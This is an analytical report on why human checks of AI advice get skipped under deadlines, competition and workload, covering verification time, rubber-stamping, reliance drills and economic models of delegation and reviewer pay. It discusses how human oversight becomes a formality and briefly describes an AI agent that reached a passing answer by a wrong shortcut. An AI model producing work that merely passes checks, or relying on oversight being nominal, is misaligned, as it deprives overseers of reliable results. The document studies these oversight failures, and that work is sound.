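# When Decisions Outpace the Checking of AI Advice: Time Pressure, Competition and Human Oversight

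## What checking AI advice takes, and why time matters

Many uses of artificial intelligence have a *human-centred design*, in which AI informs or advises and a person makes the decision. For example, a radiology program marks a suspicious shadow and a doctor makes the diagnosis, or a screening tool scores job applicants and a manager picks whom to interview. Several AI safety researchers want far more powerful systems to keep this design, because a person who can examine advice can also reject it before it does harm, while an autonomous system acts without human review. The objection is that a check may be possible but still not happen, because the decision is due before the check could finish or because a rival who skips the check will act first.

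The proposal dates back to at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI in a critique of an early AI safety organisation, now online as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to follow it or ask for another. Both kinds of program calculate which action scores highest, but a tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. Much of a tool's added safety therefore depends on what the person does with the summary.

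Later versions keep this structure. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), propose a "Scientist AI" that pursues no goals and whose answers people could question step by step. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep The Future Human*, wants people closely involved in what a system does, with no key decision delegated to it. Eric Drexler, in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options. He allowed that a decision-maker short of time might scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". The person would still have authority over the decision, but nobody would have checked the options.

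### Checkable and checked

*Verification*, or checking, is the work a person does, beyond reading the advice, to find out whether it is right before acting on it. A thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows what this definition excludes. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief that uses figures from three companies' filings and would take ninety minutes to produce by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The advice was equally checkable for both analysts, since both had the filings and knew how to use them, but only the first checked it.

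*Verification time* is how long a check of a given thoroughness takes. Thoroughness matters because a quick check can miss a fault that a longer one would find. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) that was asked to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used one fly's speed for the whole group, and by luck the result fell within the permitted tolerance. Comparing the answer with the expected value would have taken a moment, but it would have missed the fault. Finding it meant reconstructing how the agent reached the answer. In another of the paper's examples, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to produce a one-line answer to a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the messages would take about half an hour at an ordinary speed.

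A checker also needs more than time. Passi and Singh list knowledge of the system, sight of what it does, control over it and the ability to intervene in time. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. The checker also needs permission to disagree. If any of these is missing, the person could not really have checked the advice, even with another hour. The objection about time is strongest when all the other conditions are met.

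The *decision window* is the time between receiving advice and the last moment when acting on it would still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for automating software security, treats the ratio between this window and verification time as a property of each action. When the window is shorter than a competent review, a person can't realistically approve each action individually. The remaining options are to make a quicker, weaker check, act unchecked, let the opportunity pass, or settle the matter beforehand. The framework favours the last option where actions are reversible. A person sets the limits within which the machine may act at speed, then audits samples of what it did.

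If the window for a decision is longer than the review takes, the advice can be checked, but waiting may still do harm. *Delay cost* is what the decision-maker loses, for whatever reason, with each further minute, day or week of checking. Skipping a check is therefore not always lazy or careless. A person who weighs the delay cost against the chance of finding an error may sensibly decide not to check, particularly when the advice is usually right.

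This report distinguishes rubber-stamping, overreliance and automation bias. *Rubber-stamping* is approving advice without a check that could have led to its rejection. *Overreliance* is following AI advice when it is wrong. Either can occur without the other, since a person may rubber-stamp correct advice, or honestly check wrong advice, miss the error and follow it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, define overreliance more narrowly, counting only cases in which people would have solved the problem better alone. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Experiments have tested it with and without time pressure, and it could produce rubber-stamping even when nobody is in a hurry.

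### Deadlines, rivals and volume

Some deadlines are set by physical circumstances rather than competition, and nobody can extend them. A missile's course and speed fix its flight time, and an officer's check of the warning is useless unless it is finished before the missile lands. An everyday example is a driver whose navigation system recommends an exit 300 metres ahead. At 100 kilometres an hour, the driver has about eleven seconds, which is enough to glance at the road signs but far too little to compare routes.

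Other deadlines come from rivals. Suppose a couple are considering a flat that an AI valuation rates as a bargain. A surveyor could test the valuation within a week, but another buyer may sign before then. *Pre-emption* is a rival acting or finishing first, so that one's own later action loses much of its value. *Competitive pressure* is the expected loss from a rival acting first or producing more while one is still checking. For the couple, it is roughly the probability that someone else buys the flat during the week of the survey, multiplied by how much worse off they would be without it. This is part of their delay cost. The rest, such as another week's rent, would arise even if nobody else wanted the flat.

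Checkers can also receive more advice than they have time to check in a day. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a recruitment tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but in practice reads the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The problem was *decision tempo*, the number of decisions that must be made per unit of time, rather than a pressing deadline on any single application.

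If a checker has V minutes available, each check takes κ minutes and G pieces of advice arrive, the largest share that can get a full check is V/(κG), up to a maximum of one. A manager with one eight-hour day, 400 applications and ten minutes per check can check 48 of them, or 12%. If the applications double, the share halves, even though the manager works just as hard. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) adds that machines can do part of the checking. If machines do a fifth of the work and there are enough people to do half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The formula gives only a limit on capacity. It does not predict how a manager will divide their attention when there are too many applications to check, and they may well glance at every application instead of checking a few properly.

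These pressures can look alike to the person checking, but they call for different remedies. When outside events set the deadline, people can prepare earlier, speed up the check or arrange a safe default. An agreement among competitors cannot lengthen a missile's flight, but it could remove the deadline in a race between firms if they all accepted the same period of testing. When there are too many decisions to check, an organization can add checkers, make fewer decisions, or openly check a sample instead of reviewing everything in name only. To tell whether a pressure comes from competition, one can ask whether it would disappear if every rival agreed to wait.

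Competition is often partly responsible for the time pressure on reviewers, because it can increase their workload. A company that fears being undercut may double each reviewer's caseload without setting a deadline for any case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so economic pressure favours using unverified output. Reviewers in such a company experience only the queue, not the competition behind it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, points to productivity targets as one of the conditions that turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. Such targets may come from a competitor, a budget cut or habit, so evidence that overloaded people stop checking does not by itself show that competition is the cause.

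### Telling a check from a rubber stamp

The objection is about checks that do not happen, so testing it requires a way to observe whether they do. A signature is not enough to show that a check took place. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which humans appear to be in control while their actual control weakens.

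The obvious statistic is how often people overrule the machine, and it is a poor one on its own. Let q be the share of advice that is wrong, s the share of wrong advice the checker rejects, and f the share of right advice the checker rejects by mistake. The overruling rate r is then

r = qs + (1 − q)f

An overruling rate of 2% can mean that the system errs 2% of the time and the checker catches every error. It can also mean that the system errs 20% of the time and the checker catches one error in ten, in which case 18 wrong recommendations in every hundred go through. Someone who rejects 2% of recommendations at random, without looking at them, produces the same rate. Judging the checker therefore requires knowing s, the share of wrong recommendations rejected, and especially whether it is higher than f, the share of right recommendations rejected, because a person who isn't checking rejects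 wrong advice no more often than right advice.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the overruling rate with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that an operator who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That inference is sound given enough cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect checker has about a 37% chance of finding nothing to overrule in 100 recommendations. The chance falls to about 5% in 300, at which point an unbroken run of approvals starts to look suspicious. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO's warning sign is reviewers who routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it. Frequent overruling also proves little, because reviewers may be rejecting good advice, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*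 (2026) points out.

Planting errors is the most direct test because it measures s. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill: an organisation discreetly inserts mistakes into AI advice and sees whether the user rejects them. Even a short drill can be informative, since a checker who normally catches half of such mistakes would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. But the mistakes have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, the drill will overstate how well the checker catches errors. Staff who expect a trick may also check more carefully than usual, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues would run drills for nuclear command only in training, so the most realistic test would be unavailable where the stakes are highest.

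Time logs are an easier way to tell whether someone checked the AI's advice. If a person approves a forty-page file in six seconds, they did not check it. A longer time is only weak evidence of a check, since a file open for half an hour may have been left open during lunch. Logs are useful only when someone has separately established how long a real check takes.

The remaining method is to look for errors afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the machine, since any rubber-stamped decisions would be among them. In Lijo's stricter version, the auditor examines finished work without knowing whether AI helped to produce it, and also examines work done without AI. The comparison is needed because people make mistakes without AI too, and make more of them when hurried. An error in approved advice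 shows that the safeguard failed in that case. Auditors can sometimes tell from a time log whether the person skipped the check or made it and missed the error.

### Evidence for and against the objection

The objection claims that people who could check AI advice stop doing so, and that a deadline or a rival is the cause. The best support would be an experiment in which comparable people receive the same advice, only the time allowed or the presence of a competitor varies, and people catch fewer planted errors as the pressure rises. Case records could add weight if they showed that someone had the means to check, that a check would have exposed the error, and that nobody checked because of the deadline or a competitor. Evidence that organisations cut their checks when a competitor gets close and restore them when the competitor falls back would also support the claim about rivalry.

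Several findings would count against this claim. People might catch as many errors under pressure as without it, perhaps by concentrating on the advice that matters most. They might refuse to act, or delay the decision. Organisations that keep their checks might lose nothing to competitors that drop them, in which case the feared disadvantage of caution is small. Finally, people might accept bad advice just as readily when they have plenty of time. Human-centred design would then have a serious problem, but more time would not solve it because lack of time did not cause it.

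No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Arguments about competition and formal models, of either one decision-maker or several racing each other, can show when someone would gain by skipping a check, but not how often that situation arises. Field studies of competition cover real rivals, but mostly in settings without AI advice. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a time limit, usually with small stakes. The records of missile warning and air defence, and of military targeting in Gaza and Iran, including the strike on a school in Minab, involve some of the highest stakes but seldom allow a clean comparison. Financial markets provide the longest record of trades made faster than anyone can review them. AI developers face the problem themselves when they decide how long to test a new model while their competitors are releasing theirs.

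## Arguments that competition will push people out of the check, and the replies

Several writers on AI expect competition to squeeze out human checking, though none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Together their texts give four premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking takes a person time, and that time is hard to shorten.
2. AI shortens nearly everything else, so the check becomes the slowest part of the work.
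3. Whoever checks less acts sooner or produces more.
4. Rivals have to match them or lose.
5. Checking therefore shrinks to a formality.

All four premises are empirical, and each could be true in one field and false in another. The conclusion also depends on an assumption, usually unstated, that a competitor gains more from the extra speed than it loses from unchecked errors.

### The case for each step

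The slowness of human thought is central to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people think, learn and talk at roughly their present speed. If everything else moves ten times faster, people are like someone who is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

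Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay against the proposal to keep AI as an adviser, explains why a slow check becomes more of a burden as AI improves. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some steps get faster. If a person's check takes up a share h of the total time, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

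1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

which can never exceed 1/h. Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the two together can never run more than twice as fast as before.

The same arithmetic applies to slower work. Suppose a report takes nine hours to write and one hour to check. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time, and few firms would risk their reputation for that. If AI then cuts the writing to 54 minutes while the check still takes an hour, a firm that drops the check finishes in less than half the time of one that keeps it.

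Amdahl's law limits how quickly one job can be finished, but a firm with many jobs can hire more checkers and run the checks side by side. Its output then keeps up, though each job still waits an hour and the firm must pay the extra checkers' wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence as machines replace them, gives a reason to expect those wages to become hard to justify. Human experts need years of training, while a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. The paper concludes that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to become uncompetitive.

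Competition could reduce checking in two ways. Kulveit and colleagues expect that competitors who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will lose their place to those who give in. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that careful companies or countries may lower their standards to keep up. In this second case, everyone survives, but they may regret the change.

For the last step, Branwen argues that the more people use and trust an AI adviser, the less they check its answers. The essay also cites signs that operational pressure in the American drone programme was turning human controllers into "rubberstamps". In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Paul Christiano extends the point to the review of a system before anyone uses it. People who deploy AI today often have to understand the system quite well, but he expects AI to take over much of that work too.

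Most of this is forecasting, with a few illustrations. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. In the arithmetic above, if progress stalled while checking was still a tenth of the work, the reward for skipping it would stay small.

### Will checking stay slow?

The argument is much weaker where AI speeds up checking as much as it speeds up the work. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect AI systems to check facts, point out manipulative arguments and build forecasting records that people could examine before relying on the systems.

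There is also some evidence that AI advances fastest where checking is easy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers produced by leading AI agents. If the gap lasts, AI will help most with work that is easy to check. That is only partly reassuring, because firms may use AI for open-ended work before it can do that work well, and errors there take longest to find.

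A second machine can check the first, but its report of "no problems found" is also advice, and a person may accept it as readily as the first answer. The second machine helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, and someone has to establish that beforehand.

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring how long reviewers need to find a given share of planted errors, and how long the work itself takes, with and without AI tools. If both times fell by the same factor, checking would take up the same share of the job as before, so the proportional reward for skipping it would not grow.

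### Fast execution and slow plans

Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), accepts that competition will favour direct AI control where speed decides the outcome, as in missile guidance and financial trading. He denies that this extends to high-level strategy, where quality matters more than speed and mistakes do more harm. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades although it provides for very rapid retaliation. People can therefore deliberate slowly over a plan that others, or machines, will carry out quickly.

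Drexler makes a similar point about AI research. People may slow the work down if they take part in each step, but they can set its objectives or monitor it from outside without doing so. Competition could then remove people from the fast part of a process while leaving them in control of the whole. He also expects senior decision-makers to want to keep their authority, because giving up increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

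I think this reply fails when a decision depends on facts that nobody can know in advance. Planners can decide years ahead how to respond to a nuclear attack, but someone still has to check within minutes whether a radar signal is an attack. Drexler thinks that surprises requiring a completely new strategy will be rare, and he may be right, but a false alarm can do damage by triggering the existing strategy.

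His claim about research is also limited to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. He sets aside applications, where a monitor who finds a problem in a hospital or a weapons system has to interrupt something that people are relying on. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a response to his work, describes military AI as especially risky because its goals are hard to specify and the incentive to get ahead of competitors is strong.

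How widely Drexler's reply applies depends on how many important decisions allow plenty of time for review. Researchers could sample decisions from an organisation's records and compare the time available with the time a competent review would have taken. They would also need to check whether the review happened, because a board with three months to consider a merger may still not read the file until the night before the vote.

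### Could AI give people more time?

A more optimistic reply is that AI could lengthen the decision window. Someone has to collect, sort and analyse information before anyone can give advice, and the decision window is the time left between the end of that work and the last useful moment for action. If that moment comes ten hours after the first sign of an event and the work takes eight hours, two hours remain for checking. If AI cuts the work to one hour, nine remain.

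Armed forces make a version of this argument for their command systems. Drexler comes close to it when he suggests that AI could identify strategic options at superhuman speed and leave the choice to people. Forecasting might also help, since an earlier warning makes D longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers could help significantly, but they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to slow decisions down.

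The calculation works only if D stays the same. It does in a flood, because better forecasting software does not make the river rise faster. But a rival may have the same software. If the rival can now act within three hours, D falls from ten hours to three and the person is back to two hours for checking, so the faster analysis has given neither side more time to think.

Even with a fixed deadline, some of the time saved may disappear. Managers can use it to make more decisions instead of spending longer on each one. And if the system that gave the advice also selected the evidence, a serious check requires going back to the original sources, which is part of the eight hours of work that AI was supposed to save.

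The claim that AI gives decision-makers more time is plausible when deadlines are natural but doubtful when rivals set them. Organisations could test it by recording when advice arrives, when the decision is due and how long people spend checking, before and after they adopt AI.

### Do rivals really have to match?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) predicts that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades. It expects people and organisations to keep control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists the need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation among the reasons for delay. If adoption is that slow, a firm that keeps checking AI advice has time to adapt before a faster rival drives it out.

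Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence from high-stakes fields includes a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, based on predictions of, for example, criminal risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor regard safety as a major reason for this and note that regulators often enforce safety limits. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

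The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes this evidence and replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites one study that found 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another that found AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this adoption happened without any formal decision by a hospital or law firm.

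These figures are strong evidence that adoption is not slow, but weak evidence that checking has declined. According to AI Futures Project, doctors often enter a treatment plan and ask the program to look for red flags, which adds a check to their own judgement. The lawyers who cited nonexistent cases did skip an easy check, but such incidents do not show how common skipping checks is or whether competition contributed to it.

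Regulation could defeat the argument more directly. If the law requires every firm to check, no firm loses customers to a rival that doesn't. Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of autonomous systems, but expects the pressure to remain. Competition with other countries may also lead a government to weaken rules that bind every firm at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how competition between nations has become an argument against AI safeguards, and quotes Vice President Vance's warning at the Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

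Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that clinical trials delay new drugs for years, and ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient. Where it is possible, speeding up the test is probably the most useful answer to competitive pressure, since a faster test of the same quality reduces the gain from skipping it. But a regulator under pressure might describe a weaker test as more efficient.

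How much a slower competitor loses also matters. An article in *Lawfare* argues that the AI competition between the United States and China has no finish line, and that a temporary lead brings little reward because the technology spreads quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried, and describe how a leader might make a temporary advantage permanent by seizing scarce minerals or the best sites for power generation before others see their importance.

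The pressure to drop human checks surely differs by field, and Narayanan and Kapoor call AI arms races sector-specific. A trader who arrives a millisecond late may get nothing, whereas a hospital that spends another hour on a scan will seldom lose the patient to another hospital. Formal race models can show how the size of the prize changes behaviour. To learn whether firms must in practice drop their checks when competitors do, researchers would have to follow firms that kept them and compare their sales, profits and survival with those of the competitors.

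### From less checking to a formality

Rivals that have to speed up may still keep the check if errors are expensive enough. Drexler argues that human oversight adds value in engineering design because working out what people want is part of the job. A firm that removed oversight might finish sooner but deliver the wrong product.

Dropping the check is sometimes right. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Branwen recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the programs but still won games by choosing well among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who lost, including clicking on the wrong square. Players could discover this because a chess game has a clear result within hours. A lender whose bad loans fail years later lacks such quick feedback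 and could drop a check that was still worth keeping.

Competition between AI advisers might improve the advice enough to make up for less checking. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable systems. Drexler warns that the most appealing advice may win even when it is harmful, much as false news stories can attract the most attention. I think who is right depends on how much checking is done, because customers can reward reliable advice only if somebody finds out which advice was reliable. The market therefore becomes a worse substitute for checking as checking declines.

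Finally, a check can become a formality even without competition. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers lose their skill because AI does the work that used to keep them in practice, until their oversight is only "a signature". Competition may contribute, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to invest less in human skills they think AI will soon replace. But a reviewer in a monopoly could lose practice in the same way. Comparing reviewers who have used AI for equally long in more and less competitive markets would help separate the two causes. If both groups had become equally bad at finding errors, an agreement among rivals to slow down would do little, and regular practice without AI would be the better remedy.

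## When a rational person skips the check: models of one decision-maker

A reviewer who has lost no skill and faces no competitor may also stop checking, simply because another minute of it is unlikely to be worth the time. Several economists and computer scientists have modelled this choice. The people in their basic models are neither lazy nor biased, so the models show how much checking would disappear even if everyone behaved sensibly.

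### How long a check is worth

Take an invented example. Advice is wrong with probability p = 0.05, and acting on wrong advice costs L = 100. A person who checks for s minutes finds a share 1 − exp(−0.2s) of the errors, so each further minute exposes a little under a fifth of those still hidden. Each minute also has a delay cost c. The expected cost of the decision is

pL·exp(−0.2s) + cs

The first term is the loss from errors that get through and the second is the cost of waiting. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it removes more expected loss than c. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time,

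s* = 5 ln(0.2pL/c)

or zero if 0.2pL is no larger than c. With these numbers 0.2pL is 1, so checking stops once a minute costs 1.

| Error rate | Delay cost per minute | Time limit | Best check | Errors caught | Loss from missed errors | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | none | 11.5 min | 90% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 5% | 0.5 | none | 3.5 min | 50% | 2.50 | 4.23 |
| 5% | 1 | none | 0 | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
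| 1% | 0.1 | none | 3.5 min | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 2 min | 2 min | 33% | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 2 min | 2 min | 33% | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Losses from delay make the person want to check less, whatever causes them, including the risk that a rival acts first. A short decision window doesn't change how long they want to check, but it stops them from checking that long. Someone who wants 11.5 minutes but has only two will catch at most 33% of the errors, and their expected loss more than doubles. Being more diligent would not help, because they are already using all the time they have.

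As long as some checking is worthwhile, the only gain from a more accurate AI is saved time, and missed errors don't fall. If the error rate drops from 5% to 1% and a minute of checking still costs 0.1, the best check shrinks from 11.5 minutes to 3.5 and catches half of the errors instead of nine tenths. Wrong advice gets through 0.5% of the time in both cases. The expected loss from missed errors is c/0.2 at any error rate that makes checking worthwhile. Lijo proves a more general version that includes the cost of repairing errors. Once the error rate is below 0.5%, the person stops checking, and further improvements in the AI do reduce missed errors.

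This offset disappears when the time window limits how long the person can check. In two minutes the person catches 33% of errors at either error rate, so lowering the error rate from 5% to 1% cuts the loss from missed errors by four fifths. More accurate advice is therefore especially valuable to people who have to act before they can finish checking.

Lijo also shows that the loss is no longer constant if errors become easier or harder to find during the search. Nor is it constant for a document short enough to check completely, because a full check leaves no errors. Lijo's experiment used such documents. AI reviewers checked briefs containing nine figures, and looking up all nine exposed every planted error. When Lijo told them the true error rate, the reviewers looked up either none of the figures or all nine in 96% of cases. They switched from none to all between error rates of 2% and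 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. This is weak evidence about how people behave, because Lijo had written the costs of checking and of missed errors into the reviewers' instructions.

A sensible check also requires a roughly correct estimate of the error rate. If the true rate is 5% and the person believes it is 1%, they check for 3.5 minutes and their expected loss rises from 1.65 to 2.85. If they believe it is 25%, they check for almost 20 minutes, and their expected loss rises only to 2.06. When Lijo told the AI reviewers that drafts were wrong 3% of the time, although the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. None got through when the reviewers knew the true rate.

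Learning the error rate takes a lot of checking too. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.5%, someone would have to check about 600 pieces of advice and find every one correct. They would have to repeat this for a new version of the system or a different kind of task.

### When skipping the check harms others

A person is right to skip the check when they bear both the loss from bad advice and the delay from checking it, know roughly how often the advice is wrong, and would still lose more by waiting. A driver who follows a navigation system without comparing routes risks only a few wasted minutes. Skipping the check can also be right when other people's lives are at stake. A building manager who evacuates an office because an AI system detects a fire should not look for the flames first, since a false alarm does far less harm than a late evacuation.

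The same choice does harm when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose each minute of checking counts as a loss of 0.1, the error rate is 5%, and the person suffers only a tenth of the damage from a wrong act. For that person L is 10 instead of 100, and the best choice is not to check. The expected loss to everyone together, including checking time, is then 5, compared with 1.65 if the person had counted all the damage. Someone who bore half the damage would still check for eight minutes, which is most of the time they would spend if they bore all of it, and the joint expected loss would be only 1.80.

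Incentives can also produce too much checking. An official whose superiors punish errors but ignore delays may keep applicants waiting for weeks to avoid mistakes that would have harmed them less than the wait.

### Doing the work or handing it over

Workers can often also choose to do the task without AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses d, the probability of handing a task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. A detection function φ(s) gives the probability that this effort exposes an error. It starts at zero and rises with s, but more and more slowly. A worker who finds an error redoes the task.

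If the AI succeeds with probability pₐ and the worker with probability p_w, the chance of a good result is

(1 − d)p_w + d[pₐ + (1 − pₐ)φ(s)p_w]

The worker gains b from success and loses ℓ from failure. Doing the task costs C_w in effort, and checking costs C_v(s). The net benefit of checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is

Φ(s) = (1 − pₐ)[(b + ℓ)p_w − C_w]φ(s) − C_v(s)

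The expected net benefit of checking is the expected gain from catching an error minus the effort of looking. That gain is the AI's error rate, times the chance of catching an error, times the value of catching it after subtracting the effort of redoing the task. A more accurate AI has a lower error rate, which weakens the reason to check.

The worker's best choice is always to do all the work by hand, hand it all over and check it, or hand it all over unchecked. The payoff is linear in d, the share of work handed over, so if handing over some of the work is better than handing over none, handing over all of it is better still. As a result, one worker may do everything by hand while a nearly identical one hands everything over. Checking can also jump, because a worker who becomes slightly better at finding errors may switch from doing everything by hand to handing it over with a substantial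 check. Among workers who already hand everything over, checking rises gradually from zero in the basic model, but it can jump if the first moments of a check find little, as when a reviewer has to understand a long file before any error becomes visible. Huang and colleagues also show that if relying heavily on AI itself lowered the worker's payoff, the switch from manual work to delegation would be smoother, and some workers would hand over only part of their work.

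In the paper's numerical example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. Handing over a task unchecked lowers the worker's expected benefit from success by 1.4 (a tenth of 14), so the worker does better by handing it over than by doing it whenever the effort cost of doing it exceeds 1.4. A worker whose effort cost is 2, and who is too poor at finding errors for checking to be worthwhile, gains 0.6 by handing the task over unchecked, while the employer loses 2.0.

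A better AI can lower the quality of the work. Consider a faster worker who is equally poor at finding errors but needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand. When the AI's success rate is 65%, this worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, handing over the task reduces expected success by only 0.7 units, less than the effort it saves, so the worker delegates without checking. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%. A small improvement in someone's ability to check can also lower quality if it leads them to hand over work before they can catch enough of the errors.

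In an extension of their model, Huang and colleagues give the worker a limited time budget for both doing tasks and checking the AI's output. Some workers who would have done the task themselves no longer have time to do so. If they are also poor at finding errors, they delegate it to the AI without checking the output. A deadline can therefore lead to unchecked delegation by leaving too little time to check or too little time to do the task oneself. The model probably understates the problem because the budget leaves out the time needed to redo a task after finding an error, and finding an error just before a deadline helps only if the worker still has an alternative to following the advice.

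Huang and colleagues offer little evidence that real workers behave this way. They show how to fit the model to data from clinicians reading chest X-rays, using one clinician's 38 cases as an example, but they don't present this as a test of the model. The clinician got 17 cases entirely right alone and 15 with the AI, which got 14 right by itself. From these results they infer that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, an estimate that depends on the one-case difference between the clinician's score with the AI and the AI's own score.

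### Why careful reviewers become expensive

An employer who bears the loss can try to pay reviewers to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, and call the problem the human–AI contracting paradox.

A simplified derivation shows why. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth k and catches every error. The employer cannot observe the effort, so it pays w for each correct report and nothing for a wrong one. A careful reviewer ends up with w − k. One who approves everything gets (1 − p)w on average, because most of the AI's reports are right anyway. Checking pays only if

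w − k ≥ (1 − p)w, which means w ≥ k/p

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, derive the same condition for jobs in general. The extra cost of careful work replaces k, and the chance that careless work fails replaces p.

For illustration, let a check cost $5 in effort and a missed error cost the employer $10,000, and ignore basic wages.

| AI error rate | Payment per correct report that keeps the reviewer careful | Expected loss per report if nobody checks |
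|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $500 |
| 2% | $250 | $200 |
| 1% | $500 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 | $10 |

At an error rate of 5%, the employer pays for checking. At 2%, accepting the errors is cheaper, so nobody makes a check that would take $5 of effort and save $200. The employer's cost doubles from $100 to $200 even though the AI has improved. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing this paradox may rationally delay the better AI, rely on it alone, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. In this example, the employer would prefer the less reliable system until the better one's error rate fell below 1%. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also models how people working with a more accurate algorithm can do worse because they make less effort.

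More elaborate pay schemes do not remove the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that a payment proportional to the number of correct results has to grow at least as fast as 1/p. Any other scheme that rewards only correct results, including ordinary spot checks of finished work and comparisons between reviewers, also becomes more expensive without limit as p approaches zero, although the cost may rise more slowly. When almost all the advice is right, a careless reviewer's results look nearly the same as a careful one's, so an auditor learns little from a sample of them.

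The paradox depends on the employer being unable to fine reviewers for missed errors. If it could fine them $500 for each one, a wage of $5 per report would be enough at an error rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the fine would have to be $5,000, which few employees could afford, though the threat of losing a job or a professional licence may have a similar effect. Fahn and colleagues show that getting workers to take care costs the employer nothing extra if matching what they could earn elsewhere already requires a high enough wage. The problem should therefore be worst among poorly paid reviewers with few other options.

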